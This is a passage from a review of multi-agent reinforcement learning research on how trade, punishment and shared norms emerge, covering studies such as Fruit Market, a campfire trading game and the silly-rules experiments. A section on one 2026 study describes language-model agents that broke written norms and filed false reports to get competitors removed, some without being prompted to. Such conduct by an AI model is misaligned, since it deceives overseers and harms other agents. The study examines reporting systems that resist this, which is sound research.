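The third condition also made trade an Apple Farmer's only source of bananas, so a first successful swap was worth more compared with the alternatives. A cleaner test would have given each farmer some sellable fruit at the start of an episode while still letting it pick both kinds. The result nevertheless shows that agents can learn to trade without hunger, even in Fruit Market. The agents seem to have needed spare food to experiment with, and hunger was one way to get them to keep some.

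### Costly walking and older learners

Agents lost 0.25 points for each square they walked. When Johanson and colleagues raised this penalty to 1 point, trade largely disappeared. Farmers still grew fruit but ate it themselves.

In other runs with the same high walking cost, the researchers placed a marketplace in the middle of the map, a fixed square that always offered to buy and sell fruit at one price and never ran out. Agents then learned to trade consistently. Johanson and colleagues concluded that high walking costs had made trade hard to discover, because each agent had to find a partner that was itself still learning, in a different place each time. That is plausible, but a fixed marketplace also spares agents the walking needed to find a partner, so some of the trade may have come back because it had become more profitable. Removing the marketplace after training and checking whether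 the agents still traded with each other would help to settle this.

With the ordinary penalty for walking, agents traded with each other at the marketplace's price as long as the marketplace stood among the trees. When it was far outside them, most trade went back to about one apple for one banana.

The learning algorithm mattered at least as much as anything on the map. The main experiments used the V-MPO algorithm. Trade did not emerge with A2C, an older algorithm common in earlier work on social dilemmas. Eight of the sixteen A2C agents never scored above −970 points, the score for standing still all episode (30 steps before hunger sets in, then 970 steps at −1). Many of these agents had not learned to feed themselves, so they could not discover trade. In earlier versions of Fruit Market, with smaller maps and fewer possible offers, A2C agents had usually traded a little, though trade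 often stopped for hundreds of episodes at a time. A researcher using only A2C might have concluded that the full-sized world lacked something necessary for trade.

### Walls, prices and merchants

To see whether prices would differ from place to place, Johanson and colleagues made a map of three regions. Apples were plentiful on the left and bananas on the right, while the middle had equal numbers of both. Four farmers started in each region. With no walls, one apple traded for one banana everywhere. Thick walls, which blocked both walking and trading, produced three separate economies. One banana then traded for three apples on the left and one apple in the middle, while on the right three bananas traded for one apple.

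Thin walls kept agents in their own regions but let them trade across the border. Prices still differed between regions, but by less than with thick walls. The farmers earned more in total, but some earned less. For example, a Banana Farmer in the apple-rich region had been selling a scarce fruit, and its earnings fell once its neighbours could buy bananas from across the border.

Agents in the middle region could now buy a fruit where it was cheap and sell it where it was expensive. At first none did, because they could grow enough fruit to sell. Merchants appeared only when the researchers cut the number of trees in the middle region to a quarter or less. With a quarter of the trees, an Apple Farmer there could buy three apples for one banana on one side and sell them at two apples for three bananas on the other, turning one banana into four and a half. To begin, though, the farmer had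 to give up a banana it could have eaten immediately for 8 points, in return for apples worth only 3 points to eat.

Two of the four Apple Farmers in the middle region learned to do this early in training, and so did two of the four Banana Farmers. These four merchants bought roughly half of the fruit they were supposed to grow. The Apple merchants earned 22% more than the other two Apple Farmers in the region (945 points per episode against 776), and the Banana merchants earned 32% more than the other two Banana Farmers (1,237 against 934). These gaps may overstate the benefit of being a merchant, since the agents that discovered this trade could have been better learners in other ways. The comparison also included only eight agents, and one of those counted as a non-merchant had started buying apples late in training.

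Price differences were not enough to create merchants. On the map without walls, two very different prices emerged when the middle region had a tenth of its usual trees, yet no agent became a merchant. Agents could walk to the fruit themselves, and every group earned more than the average merchant did on the walled map with equally few trees.

### Where the textbook failed

Prices in Fruit Market generally followed supply, so apples were more expensive when apple trees were rarer. Demand had less consistent effects. When Johanson and colleagues multiplied everyone's reward for eating apples by five, the price of apples rose but farmers grew hardly any more of them. When they raised the reward for Banana Farmers alone, they expected those farmers to outbid each other, but neither price nor production rose, even though each apple was now worth 40 points to a buyer. Production may have responded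 weakly because the penalty for walking was small, so farmers were already picking about as much as they could. With the marketplace and the larger walking penalty, production rose steadily with price.

A more surprising failure came from an action that let agents accept the best nearby offer, which was meant to make trade easier. Agents traded more and earned more in total, but in all fourteen runs with different numbers of trees, one role ended up making all the offers while the other only accepted them. The price shifted in favour of the role making the offers. With equal numbers of trees, Banana Farmers earned almost 1,500 points per episode and Apple Farmers just over 1,000, although neither role had a built-in advantage.

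This probably happened because accepting is easier to learn than choosing among eighteen offers. The role that learned to accept first kept accepting, and the other role then learned to ask for more. Each of the fourteen settings had only one run, so the individual prices are uncertain, but fourteen shifts in the same direction are unlikely to be chance. Like the single-entrance maps in Perolat's orchard, this small change in the rules produced lasting inequality among agents that started out equal.

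### Swapping food around a campfire

*Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023) returned to the plain actions that had failed in Fruit Market. Its world, the Trading Game, is a small grid with fruit in the left-hand corners and greens in the right-hand corners. Each of the four agents can move, wait, pick up either food, or put down half a unit of either. At each step, an agent automatically eats a tenth of a unit of each food it is carrying. It earns 1 point if it eats both kinds and 0.1 if it eats only one.

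All four agents have the same abilities and tastes. They have something to trade only because one may come back with fruit and another with greens. Johanson and colleagues considered a similar design, with identical farmers and separate growing areas. They chose fixed roles instead because, in their experience, agents learned to gather both foods for themselves much more easily than they learned to trade.

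In the Trading Game, days and nights last 24 steps each. A day is long enough to empty one patch of food, but not to collect both kinds, and an agent that stays out after dark to gather the other loses up to 10 points per step. The only place without a penalty at night is a 3-by-3 area around a campfire in the middle. All four agents therefore spend the night within a few steps of each other, carrying food and with little else to do.

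After about 10,000 rounds of training, the agents foraged by day and returned to the fire at night, but for another 45,000 rounds they waited there until morning without trading. Then they began to swap food, at first only about half a unit over three nights. Thousands of rounds later, trade levelled off at around nine units of each food over three nights, which Garbus and Pollack judged to be close to the practical maximum. It could take four days of computing before a pair began to trade reliably.

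In four of the five runs, the agents formed two pairs that traded in the same way. The partners stood on neighbouring squares and each dropped half a unit of food. They then changed places, picked up what the other had left, and went back to do it again. This is more complicated than swapping on one shared square, but because agents in this game move one after another, separate squares give each of them time to take its food back if the other leaves none in return.

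### Cheating partners and outside thieves

To test whether the routine protected against cheating, Garbus and Pollack took control of one agent in each pair and made it cheat. Sometimes it dropped food, waited for the other agent to do the same, and took its own food back before going for the other's. At other times it went straight for the other agent's food without dropping any. In every pair, the intended victim took its food back in time.

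This is more caution than the stakes seem to require. Half a unit of food eaten alone lasts five steps and earns 0.5 points. After a swap, an agent can eat both foods together for those five steps and earn 5 points, so it gains 4.5 points if the swap succeeds and loses only 0.5 if it is cheated. Garbus and Pollack suggest that the agents guarded their food so closely because this gave their partners a reason to give food in return. The routine also requires very little trust, since each agent risks only half a unit at a time and can usually get it back. In effect, the agents had built a rough version of atomic exchange from ordinary moves.

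It did not protect them from outsiders. When the researchers steered an agent from the other pair into the middle of a swap, they stole food from seven of the eight pairs. Some pairs ignored the intruder. Others would not start trading while it stood next to them, or stopped after the first theft. A pair might guard against one outsider and ignore another. Because the researchers staged these thefts, the test measured how well the agents guarded their food, not how often they would have robbed each other.

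The agents' willingness to trade also depended on their partner. When the researchers kept the usual partners away from the fire, some of the remaining agents traded with each other almost as much as normal, but many exchanged nothing. Each agent could recognise the other three, and many had apparently learned to trade with one particular neighbour rather than to trade in general.

In the fifth run, the agents divided up the food differently. One gathered both kinds and had little need to trade. Two others, Blue and Orange, shared a patch of fruit, while Pink had a patch of greens to itself. At night, Pink dropped some greens away from Blue. Orange went to collect them, and Pink and Blue traded while Orange was gone. When the researchers took control of Pink and didn't drop greens for Orange, Orange got in the way of the trade and moved onto the square where Blue had just put down fruit.

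Garbus and Pollack compare this to tolerated theft among foragers. Here, refusing led to a lost trade rather than a fight, so the gift could equally be called a bribe. The same pattern appeared in three of ten further runs in which one food was more plentiful than the other. The software had no action for stealing or punishing, but once the agents had learned to trade, they could disrupt trades and so demand gifts for not doing so.

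Those ten runs also suggest how trade begins. Agents with plenty of one food at first dropped some of it without getting anything back, since food they would never eat was worth nothing to them. Agents with the scarcer food then began to give some of theirs in return, which made the first group drop more. The exchange rate settled close to one-for-one, even though the supply was six units to four. Garbus and Pollack don't explain why. The reason may be the same one that kept prices fixed under exact matching in Fruit Market, since changing the price would have required both partners to change their routine together.

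### With less darkness

Garbus and Pollack repeated the experiment with weaker darkness penalties, running five trials at each level.

| Maximum penalty per step in the dark | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| 10 | Gathered one food each, stayed by the fire and swapped |
| 3 | Stayed out later to gather both foods and traded less |
| 0 | Had no reason to gather at the fire; sometimes dropped surplus food but got little back |

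Agents earned the most under the harshest darkness penalty. When the maximum penalty was 3, they stayed out so much longer that they lost more points to darkness in total than agents facing a maximum of 10. With no penalty, agents gave each other slightly more food than at 3, but most of this giving was one-way. Even ten days of training did not produce regular swaps.

These runs show that darkness mattered, but it had two effects. It kept the agents together for long periods, and it made gathering both foods harder. Without it, they had less opportunity to learn to trade and less to gain from trading. There is some evidence that time together mattered in its own right. In the runs without a penalty, agents carrying different foods often came close enough to swap but did not, so brief encounters were apparently not enough. The two effects could be separated by placing rough ground between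 the patches, which would also make gathering both foods harder, and running that version with and without a campfire.

### Two ways to make trade learnable

Garbus and Pollack think that trade by dropping food failed in Fruit Market because agents there did not deal repeatedly with the same partner. In theory, repeated dealings make it worthwhile to return a favour. But the two worlds differ in many ways besides the campfire.

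| | Fruit Market | Trading Game |
|---|---|---|
| Why both sides gain | Different skills and tastes | Different foods gathered that day |
| How food changes hands | The software swaps it in one step | Agents put it down and pick it up |
| Why agents have food to spare | The hunger penalty makes a reserve useful | They can eat only a little per step |
| How partners meet | By walking around the map | By spending the night at one fire |
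| Who meets | Ten agents drawn from sixteen each episode | The same four agents every time |

Agents in the Trading Game could not eat all their food at once, so they never faced the problem that hunger solved in Fruit Market. Nobody has reported adding a campfire to Fruit Market without changing its other features, so it is uncertain how much of the difference in results was due to the campfire.

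The two experiments show that neither enforced exchange nor enforced closeness is strictly necessary. Agents in Fruit Market traded with nothing keeping them together, because the software made every swap safe and so made the first successful trade easier. Agents in the Trading Game had no such protection, but they spent so many nights side by side that a few accidental gifts could lead to a routine. Regular trade did not appear when both features were missing, as in Fruit Market with only "drop" or "give" and in the Trading Game without darkness. This suggests that learners like these need one or the other, though they might need neither with a better algorithm or much longer training.

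Training cannot replace the potential to gain from trade, because a self-interested agent will not keep making trades that leave it worse off. Differences in skill, taste or even just location can create these gains.

### Later trading worlds

Later researchers have mostly built new worlds rather than rerun these two experiments, and many of those worlds have exchange built in. *A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Study of Evolution of Communication and Teaching* (2024) describes one such market in the AI Economist, a simulated economy where agents gather wood and stone and build houses. The agents have 44 trading actions, which are bids and asks for each material at eleven prices from 0 to 10 coins. As Johanson and colleagues explain, the software matches orders automatically, even between agents that are far apart. All the agents also share one network, so once two copies discover a trade,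 every copy can learn from it. Agents are rewarded for coins directly, so researchers cannot use this economy to test whether agents would come to use money by themselves. They cannot use Fruit Market either, because it has only two goods and no third to serve as money.

*History Matters* (Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) uses virtual money to keep track of favours. In its introductory example, agent A can give up 0.1 points so that B gains 1, and B can later give A 9 points without losing any. If B can respond to what A did earlier, there is a stable outcome in which A helps and B repays it. If B can respond only to the current state of the world, A has no reason to help. A learner may struggle to use a long history of such favours, so the paper proposes giving each agent a money balance that summarises it. The software tracks the balances and limits transfers, so this is another enforced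 means of exchange, but it could carry a debt forward in time.

Agents can also learn to hand over goods without getting anything in return if they share the same reward. Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Craftax*, built a survival game in which a Forager, a Miner and a Warrior need each other's supplies. An agent can broadcast a request for a resource, and another can send it from any distance within ten time steps. The receiver doesn't have to send anything back, because all three share the points any of them earns. This is close to the "give" action that failed in Fruit Market, but here the giver benefits when the receiver does well.

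Even so, the amount of trade depended on the learning algorithm. Al Omari and colleagues ran each of three algorithms three times. Agents traded most under MAPPO, which uses information about the whole game to evaluate each agent's situation during training. They traded less under a version in which each agent learned independently, and least under a third method, where the Warrior never obtained the stone it needed to make a stone sword. Although the MAPPO agents traded most, they finished with the lowest total score of the three.

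## Why would a self-interested agent pay to punish others?

The agents around Garbus and Pollack's campfire had no action for punishing a thief, and adding one might not have helped much. Chasing a thief takes time that the chaser could spend eating, while everyone who trades at the fire benefits if the thief stops, so each agent would do best if another did the chasing.

Second-order free riding means obeying a norm but leaving others to punish violators. Punishment can solve a social dilemma by making selfish behaviour less rewarding, but it creates a new dilemma of the same kind, because an orderly group is a public good and those who punish sacrifice some of their own reward to maintain it.

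### Boldness and vengefulness

Robert Axelrod, who had run the prisoner's dilemma tournament, simulated this problem in a 1986 paper, *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt the simulation from his description. Twenty agents each get one opportunity per round to defect. A defector gains 3 points and each of the other nineteen agents loses 1, so the group loses 16 overall. For each opportunity, the program draws a random number S between 0 and 1, which is the known chance that any given agent will see the defection. An agent that sees a defection can punish it, which takes 9 points from the defector and 2 from the punisher.

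Two inherited traits, boldness and vengefulness, determine what an agent does. It defects whenever its boldness is higher than S, and its vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a defection it has seen. After every four rounds, agents that scored well above average leave two offspring, those well below leave none, and the rest leave one. Random mutations occasionally change a trait. The mix of traits in the population changes over the generations, although individual agents don't learn.

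In a population like this, an agent's success depends on how its score compares with everyone else's. Suppose all the agents punish every defection they see. A defector starts 4 points ahead of the others, because it gains 3 and each of them loses 1. Each of the nineteen then sees the defection with probability S, takes 9 points from the defector and pays 2. On average, the defector loses 171S points and each of the others loses 2S. Defecting therefore puts an agent ahead only if

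4 > 169S

or, in other words, if the chance of being seen is below about 2.4%. A fully vengeful population would have hardly any defection.

A vengeful agent loses many points when there are many defections to punish. Suppose everybody is as bold as possible, and only one agent punishes the defections it sees. It sees about half of the nineteen defections in each round and loses 19 points by punishing them. Its punishments take away 85.5 points in total, an average of 4.5 points from each of its nineteen rivals. The punisher therefore falls 14.5 points behind the average rival every round, and its offspring become rare.

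Axelrod ran this simulation five times for 100 generations. The runs ended in three different ways, but he concluded that the norm against defecting would usually collapse. Galan and Izquierdo ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations and found that it usually did. They also showed mathematically, treating the traits as continuous, that a single mutant could disrupt every state except the one where everybody is fully bold and nobody punishes.

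### Punishing those who look away

Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a norm about enforcing other norms. Agents now also punished anyone they caught ignoring a defection. As with punishing a defection, the punisher lost 2 points and the target lost 9. In all five of his 100-generation runs, the agents stopped defecting almost entirely.

Galan and Izquierdo got the same result after 100 generations, but when they let the simulation continue, the norm usually collapsed, partly because of its own success. When boldness is very low, agents defect only when hardly anyone can see them, so an agent that sees a defection and doesn't punish it is also unlikely to be caught. Sometimes nobody defects for a while. Vengefulness then has no effect on anyone's score and can drift down by chance until too few agents are willing to punish a bold mutant when one appears.

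The payoffs also heavily favoured the metanorm. In a single round, an agent could gain 3 points by defecting and lose up to 171 if all the others punished it. It could lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. When Galan and Izquierdo cut to a tenth the points that this second kind of punishment took from both the punisher and the punished, the norm soon collapsed. They considered the milder version more realistic, citing the observation that people may grumble at a colleague who is late for a meeting but seldom at those who don't complain about it. The norm also collapsed sooner when the mutation rate was lower, or when the program chose which agents reproduced by repeatedly picking two at random and copying the one with the higher score.

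Oddly, the agents established the norm much more often when defecting was more tempting. They did so in almost all runs when the gain from defecting was 10 points instead of 3. By the calculation above, an agent in a fully vengeful population now gains from defecting when the chance of being seen is below 11/169, or 6.5%. Agents therefore defect often enough for others to catch those who fail to punish, and vengefulness stays high.

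Axelrod's first conclusion, that the ability to punish is not enough on its own, therefore still holds, but his second holds only in a weaker form. Metanorms can establish a norm quickly and maintain it for many generations, but whether it lasts depends on details of the model that he had no strong reason to prefer.

It also depends on Axelrod's decision to have one trait, vengefulness, govern both kinds of punishment. If the two were separate, an agent could punish defectors but ignore those who failed to punish, to avoid losing payoff. Galan and Izquierdo doubted that the norm could last in that case. The metanorm moves the free-riding problem up one level, from punishing defectors to punishing those who don't punish them, and the single trait keeps it from moving up another.

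*Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* reports that human metanorms vary substantially between societies, which suggests that people learn how to punish. Axelrod's agents didn't need to learn this, because punishing was a single action that always succeeded.

### Berries, poison and a bounty

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) studied neural networks that had to learn punishment from scratch. Eight agents, drawn from a population of twelve, spend 1,000 time steps gathering berries of 24 colours. Each berry is worth 4 points, and there are enough for everyone. Pink berries are poisonous, but the poison takes effect only after 100 steps, when it cuts the value of every further berry to 1 point. By then the agent has eaten many other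 berries, which makes it very hard to learn that the pink one caused the harm.

The agents also have a beam. An agent that hits another with it loses 20 points, and the target loses 35. In some versions of the game, certain berries are taboo, and eating one marks the agent with a colour that the others can see but it cannot. Whoever hits a marked agent with the beam receives a bounty of 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and the mark then disappears. Hitting an unmarked agent brings no bounty.

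Suppose an agent has not yet learned to recognise marks, and its target is marked with probability p. Ignoring the time spent aiming, its expected gain from a hit is

35p − 20

The expected gain from a hit is positive only if p, the chance that the target is marked, is above 20/35, or about 57%. If two of an agent's seven companions are marked and it picks a target at random, it loses 10 points per hit on average. Untrained agents therefore have good reason to stop firing before they discover that the beam can earn them points. Even a net gain of 15 points is worth slightly less than four berries, and an agent would miss out on more than that during a long chase.

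Köster and colleagues compared three versions of the game, which differed only in which berries were taboo.

| Condition | Taboo berries | Time spent poisoned | Group's total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | None | Did not fall with training | Lowest once early learning was over |
| Important rule | The poisonous one | Fell | Higher than with no rules |
| Silly rule | The poisonous one and a harmless one | Fell faster and further | Highest in the middle of training |

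The first taboo helped because it replaced a vague loss 100 steps after eating the berry with a sharp loss soon after eating it. This benefit more than made up for the harm from punishment, even though each justified hit lowered the group's total score by 20 points.

The benefit of the second taboo is more surprising, because it put a harmless berry off limits and gave agents another reason to shoot each other. The researchers trained fifteen populations under each set of taboos and divided the training into ten equal periods. Groups with the second taboo earned significantly more than groups with only one in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods (p = 0.0005, 0.003 and 0.022). The first two differences remained significant after correction for the ten comparisons. Later in training, agents with two taboos also ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with one.

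An earlier version of the paper, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), reports, however, that the extra taboo increased groups' rewards only in the intermediate stages of learning, although it continued to protect them from poison. The paper suggests that upholding a useless norm reduces reward, or that agents avoiding poison may have become slower and more cautious in general.

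### Why a pointless taboo helped

Köster and colleagues explain the result by the order in which the agents learned. The agents first stopped hitting unmarked companions, then became better at hitting marked ones. They learned to avoid the forbidden berries only once punishment had become quick and reliable.

Agents need the same skills to punish violations of any taboo. They have to notice the mark, approach the violator and aim. But they have to learn to avoid each taboo colour of berry separately. With a second taboo, more agents were marked early in training, so agents had more chances to practise punishing. Once they were good at it, any agent that ate a pink berry was also likely to be hit soon afterwards.

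Some of the evidence for this comes from comparing populations trained under the same rules. With one taboo, populations that punished more in the first fifth of training spent much less time poisoned in the second fifth (r = −0.79). With two taboos, the correlation was weaker (r = −0.39) and, with only fifteen populations, could easily have been due to chance.

The researchers also tested agents from various points in training by placing each one, with learning turned off, in an empty room with a single berry or a single marked agent. Agents trained with the silly rule were quicker to punish the marked agent and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry. Again, early punishing predicted later avoidance clearly with one taboo (r = −0.86) and less clearly with two (r = −0.46, p = 0.085).

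The experiment cleanly ablates the silly rule, so there is little doubt that the rule caused the improvement. It is plausible but less certain that the rule helped by giving agents more practice. A direct test would keep the single taboo and provide the practice another way, such as by adding scripted agents that constantly eat the poisonous berry during early training. If practice is what matters, learners should improve just as much without having to give up a harmless berry.

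### Finding out whether anyone enforces the rules

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) introduced the term "silly rule" for a rule whose observance has no direct effect on anyone else's welfare. One of its examples comes from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows, yet on nine foraging trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine. They use only dark feathers, except for one man who makes extra-long arrows with brightly coloured feathers. The others mock him, and he does not socialise with the village.

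Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offered a different explanation of why such rules might be useful. In their model, some members of a group always punish violations and the rest never do, but nobody knows how many punishers there are. Members meet in pairs, one as a potential victim and the other as a bystander. If the interaction involves an important rule, the victim gains 1 point when the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise. If it involves a silly rule, the victim neither gains nor loses points but still learns whether the bystander is a punisher. Members can permanently leave the group at any time, and staying is worthwhile only if punishers are common enough.

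A member estimates the share of punishers as α/(α + β), where α and β are the numbers of punishers and non-punishers it has seen, each plus a starting value that reflects its prior belief. Suppose a false rumour leaves it with α = 4 and β = 6, an estimate of 40%, when the true share is 80%. After ten more interactions, eight of them with punishers, its estimate rises to 12/20, or 60%. If all ten involve important rules, it risks losing a point each time it is the victim, whereas if nine involve silly rules, it can lose at most one point to bad enforcement while correcting its estimate.

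In simulations with groups of 100, the groups with many silly rules kept more of their members after a false alarm of this sort. They also broke up faster when punishers really had become too rare, which was better for the members because they no longer benefited from staying. Both results required the silly rules to use up few points. Punishers gave up a small amount in every interaction to signal their willingness to punish. When this was 0.02 points, groups with the most silly rules quickly collapsed, while those with the fewest survived. If 95% of interactions involve silly rules, a punisher gives up 0.02 points twenty times for every important interaction, a total of 0.4 points, when the most it can gain from the important one is 1.

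Members in this model already know how to punish and what counts as a violation, so they only need to find out whether enough others will enforce the rules. Köster's agents have to learn what the beam does and when to use it. The first version of that study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement and compliance behaviors* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), presented its results as an extension of the earlier idea, but the two explanations have different implications. If silly rules help by providing practice, their benefit should fade as agents become skilled, which fits the temporary gain in reward. If they help by providing information, they should remain useful whenever people join or leave the group, however skilled its members are.

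A newcomer can benefit from that information only if it can work out which behaviour the group is enforcing. Language models are bad at this. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) added a small model to a discussion between two others about difficult exam questions. The two shared their reasoning only if the newcomer followed an arbitrary rule, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". Otherwise, they gave no useful reply and no explanation.

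A newcomer that could consult a record of the last ten discussions mostly failed to learn the rule, even with a frontier model. Adding a separate component for inferring and applying norms helped a good deal. But newcomers also copied habits that the group did not enforce, even when the researchers penalised this. Children also copy unnecessary actions, but less so when copying puts them at a disadvantage or when they have another explanation for the behaviour.

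An agent can give up much less by excluding another agent than by firing a beam at it. In Wynn and colleagues' experiment, the two established members gave up little by ignoring a weaker newcomer. However, the researchers had fixed this response in advance, so the experiment does not show whether the members would have chosen to enforce the rule themselves.

### Who supplies the bounty?

Köster's agents punish because each justified hit earns them 15 points. An agent that leaves punishment to others misses those points, so there is no second-order free riding to overcome. Köster et al. compare this to medieval Iceland, where an official could declare an act unlawful but there were no public enforcers. Ordinary citizens enforced the law and could take an outlaw's property without consequences.

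In the simulation, the software decided which berries were taboo, marked every violator without error and guaranteed a reward for punishing them. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore did not show that punishment would evolve. Their experiment shows how agents learn to enforce a rule once enforcement is rewarded, but not where the rule and the reward come from. An environment in which agents can learn from public sanctions which acts are forbidden would partly address where the rule comes from.

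For the second, Köster and colleagues mention several possibilities from research on human evolution. If people already punish those who fail to punish, a slight tendency to copy the majority could be enough to keep them doing so. Helping a victim to retaliate might earn the victim's gratitude and a reward. Or punishers might signal that they are willing to act and go ahead only when enough others have signalled too, so that nobody bears the whole burden alone. The researchers also expect that if their game marked agents for ignoring a violation, the others would learn to punish that as well. That would reproduce Axelrod's metanorm, but the reward for punishing would still come from the software.

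### False accusations

Losing 20 points each time they fired the beam also discouraged agents from punishing the innocent in Köster's game. If they lost only 5, an agent would break even when its target had a 5/35, or one in seven, chance of being marked. It would then gain points on average by firing at random whenever more than one of its seven companions was marked. Agents can also gain from weakening innocent neighbours when they compete for a limited reward, but food in this game was plentiful, so they had no such incentive.

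*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested language-model agents in three competitive settings: marketing on social media, rival chatbot services and a shared fishery. Half of the agents generally followed the written norms. The other half were prone to misbehave because the researchers had either trained them on unrelated bad advice and insecure code or instructed them to win aggressively. Any agent could report another, and in the simplest system a single report removed the accused agent.

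The badly behaved agents broke the norms more often and filed false reports against competitors. Some did this though nothing in their training or instructions had suggested it. In the marketing and chatbot settings, when the badly behaved agents had been trained on unrelated material, the system removed well-behaved agents almost as fast as badly behaved ones.

In the fishery, those same trained agents mostly reported real violations. Ye and Steinhardt's explanation is that removing any rival, even an innocent one, helps a marketer, whereas a fisher benefits most from removing those who deplete the stock. However, agents instructed to win aggressively made so many false accusations in the fishery that most agents were gone within three rounds.

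Checking reports before acting on them helped in all twelve combinations of setting and type of bad agent, even though a small language model did the checking. But a false accuser lost nothing when the checker rejected its report, and could try again. Removing accusers whose reports failed the check worked very well against the most determined abusers, but it also punished honest mistakes, and in two of the twelve combinations it did worse than no check at all. The most consistent system reduced an agent's influence each time it made a false report, and ranked first or second in eleven of the twelve combinations.

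Well-behaved agents had little reason to leave reporting to others in any of these settings. They lost nothing by reporting a real violation, they were instructed to report violations, and a successful report removed a competitor.

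## How do agents come to agree on what is forbidden?

Ye and Steinhardt gave their agents a written list of norms, and in Köster's berry game the software marked every violator, so the agents in both studies never had to settle what counted as an offence. Agents without a list or marks do have to settle this, because punishment deters only if enough of them punish the same things. If one agent fires at idlers and another fires at anyone who picks berries early, an agent that is fired at whatever it does has no reason to change its behaviour.

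### Two buyers and a seller

*What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011) reduces the problem of agreeing on what is forbidden to two buyers who pay a seller in advance. The seller can save money by delivering late or sending inferior goods. No court will intervene, so the only penalty is that buyers may refuse to buy next time.

Suppose the price is 10 and proper delivery costs the seller 6, so each honest sale earns it 4. The seller values a profit in the next period at 90% of the same profit now. Cheating one buyer saves 6. If only that buyer boycotts, the seller loses 3.6 and cheating pays. If both boycott, it loses 7.2 and cheating does not pay. With price P, delivery cost c and discount factor δ, one boycotter is too few and two are enough when

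δP/(1 + δ) < c < 2δP/(1 + 2δ)

Both buyers therefore have to boycott over the same deliveries, but each judges deliveries by its own standards. One may care about packaging because of how its warehouse works, and the other cannot reproduce that reasoning. They need a classification scheme that they share and that divides actions into those that may be punished and those that may not. In Hadfield and Weingast's examples, a third party such as a merchants' guild or the elders of a village provides this scheme.

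In the model, buyers will back a scheme only if it covers everyone's complaints, stays fairly stable and lets people bring new ones. A buyer that joins a boycott over somebody else's bad delivery gives up a profitable purchase. It does this to show that it still backs the scheme, which makes sense only if it expects the scheme to protect its own purchases later. In a later review, *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), Hadfield and Weingast treat coordinating punishment and giving people an incentive to punish as separate tasks.

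Their model takes the third party as given and does not explain why a group would listen to it. In practice, people may ignore an official scheme. *Normative Modules* (2024) gave a language-model agent a component for predicting what the community and an institution would each criticise, so that the agent could learn whether the institution's verdicts mattered. The agent learned to ignore the institution when enough other agents did.

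### Building a rule out of punishments

Without a third party to declare what is forbidden, the only evidence may be whom the group's members have punished so far. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, tested whether learning agents could develop norms from that evidence.

In Allelopathic Harvest, one of the two games, sixteen agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster as its share of the berry plants rises, so the group gets the most food by planting a single colour. Half the agents earn 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other half get the same rewards with green in place of red. All of them would rather eat than plant. The other game, Clean Up with Startup Problem, has two kinds of pollution in the river. If agents clean both kinds equally, no apples grow, so the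 agents have to agree on which kind to clean and also get some of them to clean it.

In both games, an agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted or the pollution it last cleaned, and can turn grey if it eats without working. Agents can also fire a beam that freezes its target for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterwards subtracts 10 points and removes the target for another 25 steps.

Whenever one agent had another in range, the environment showed every agent what the first one saw and whether it fired. Each agent used these records to train its own classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would fire at the agent in view. An agent received a bonus, α, for firing when its classifier predicted that the group would fire, and a penalty, β, for firing when it predicted that the group would not. In Clean Up, α was 1 point, the same as the reward for an apple, and β was 2.

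Early in training, agents fire roughly at random, or at competitors. If they hit blue agents a little more often than red ones, the classifiers learn the difference. Firing at blue agents then earns a bonus, which makes the difference larger and easier to predict. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

Over 20 runs of Allelopathic Harvest, groups with the classifier and bonus planted an average of more than half of their berries in one colour, and earned more than groups without them. In ten runs of Clean Up, groups with the classifier and bonus favoured one kind of pollution and again earned more. The number of shots stayed about the same in Allelopathic Harvest and rose in Clean Up, so the improvement came from a change in whom the agents hit.

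Vinitsky and colleagues then altered one component at a time in Clean Up, with ten runs of each version.

| Change | Group's earnings |
|---|---|
| Agents learn only from punishments they observe themselves | Above the groups with no classifier, below those with public sanctions |
| Bonus and penalty both 0.9, slightly less than an apple | Slightly lower than with the original values |
| Classifiers keep learning throughout training | High early on, then a quick decline |

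Public sanctions therefore helped, but some agreement was possible without them. The decline in the last row is more troubling. Once agents stop breaking a rule, the classifiers get no new examples of violations and may forget the rule, or they may learn from stray shots at cooperating agents. In the main experiments, the researchers avoided this problem by freezing the classifiers at a preset point, so the agreement lasted partly because the agents could no longer revise it.

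Every version that gave agents the classifier's prediction also gave them a bonus for acting on it, so the experiments don't show whether self-interested agents would have enforced the rule if they had known it but received no bonus.

### A berry that nobody prefers

Some groups in Allelopathic Harvest settled on blue berries, which no agent likes best. How bad this is depends on the comparison. Each plant's growth rate is proportional to its colour's share, so total growth is proportional to r² + g² + b², where r, g and b are the three shares. An even mixture gives 1/3 and a single colour gives 1. Multiplying by the average points per berry gives:

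| Planting | Growth | Average points per berry | Food value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mixture | 1/3 | 4/3 | 0.44 |
| All blue | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All red or all green | 1 | 3/2 | 1.5 |

Not counting the time spent planting and punishing, a blue norm gives the group a third less than a red or green one, but more than twice what it would get from an even mixture. A blue norm is also hard to leave, because a lone agent that plants red gets a slow-growing plant and may get shot. Vinitsky and colleagues warn that in other games their agents might settle only on harmful or deeply unfair norms, because the bonus rewards agreement on any norm, good or bad.

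### Who supplied what

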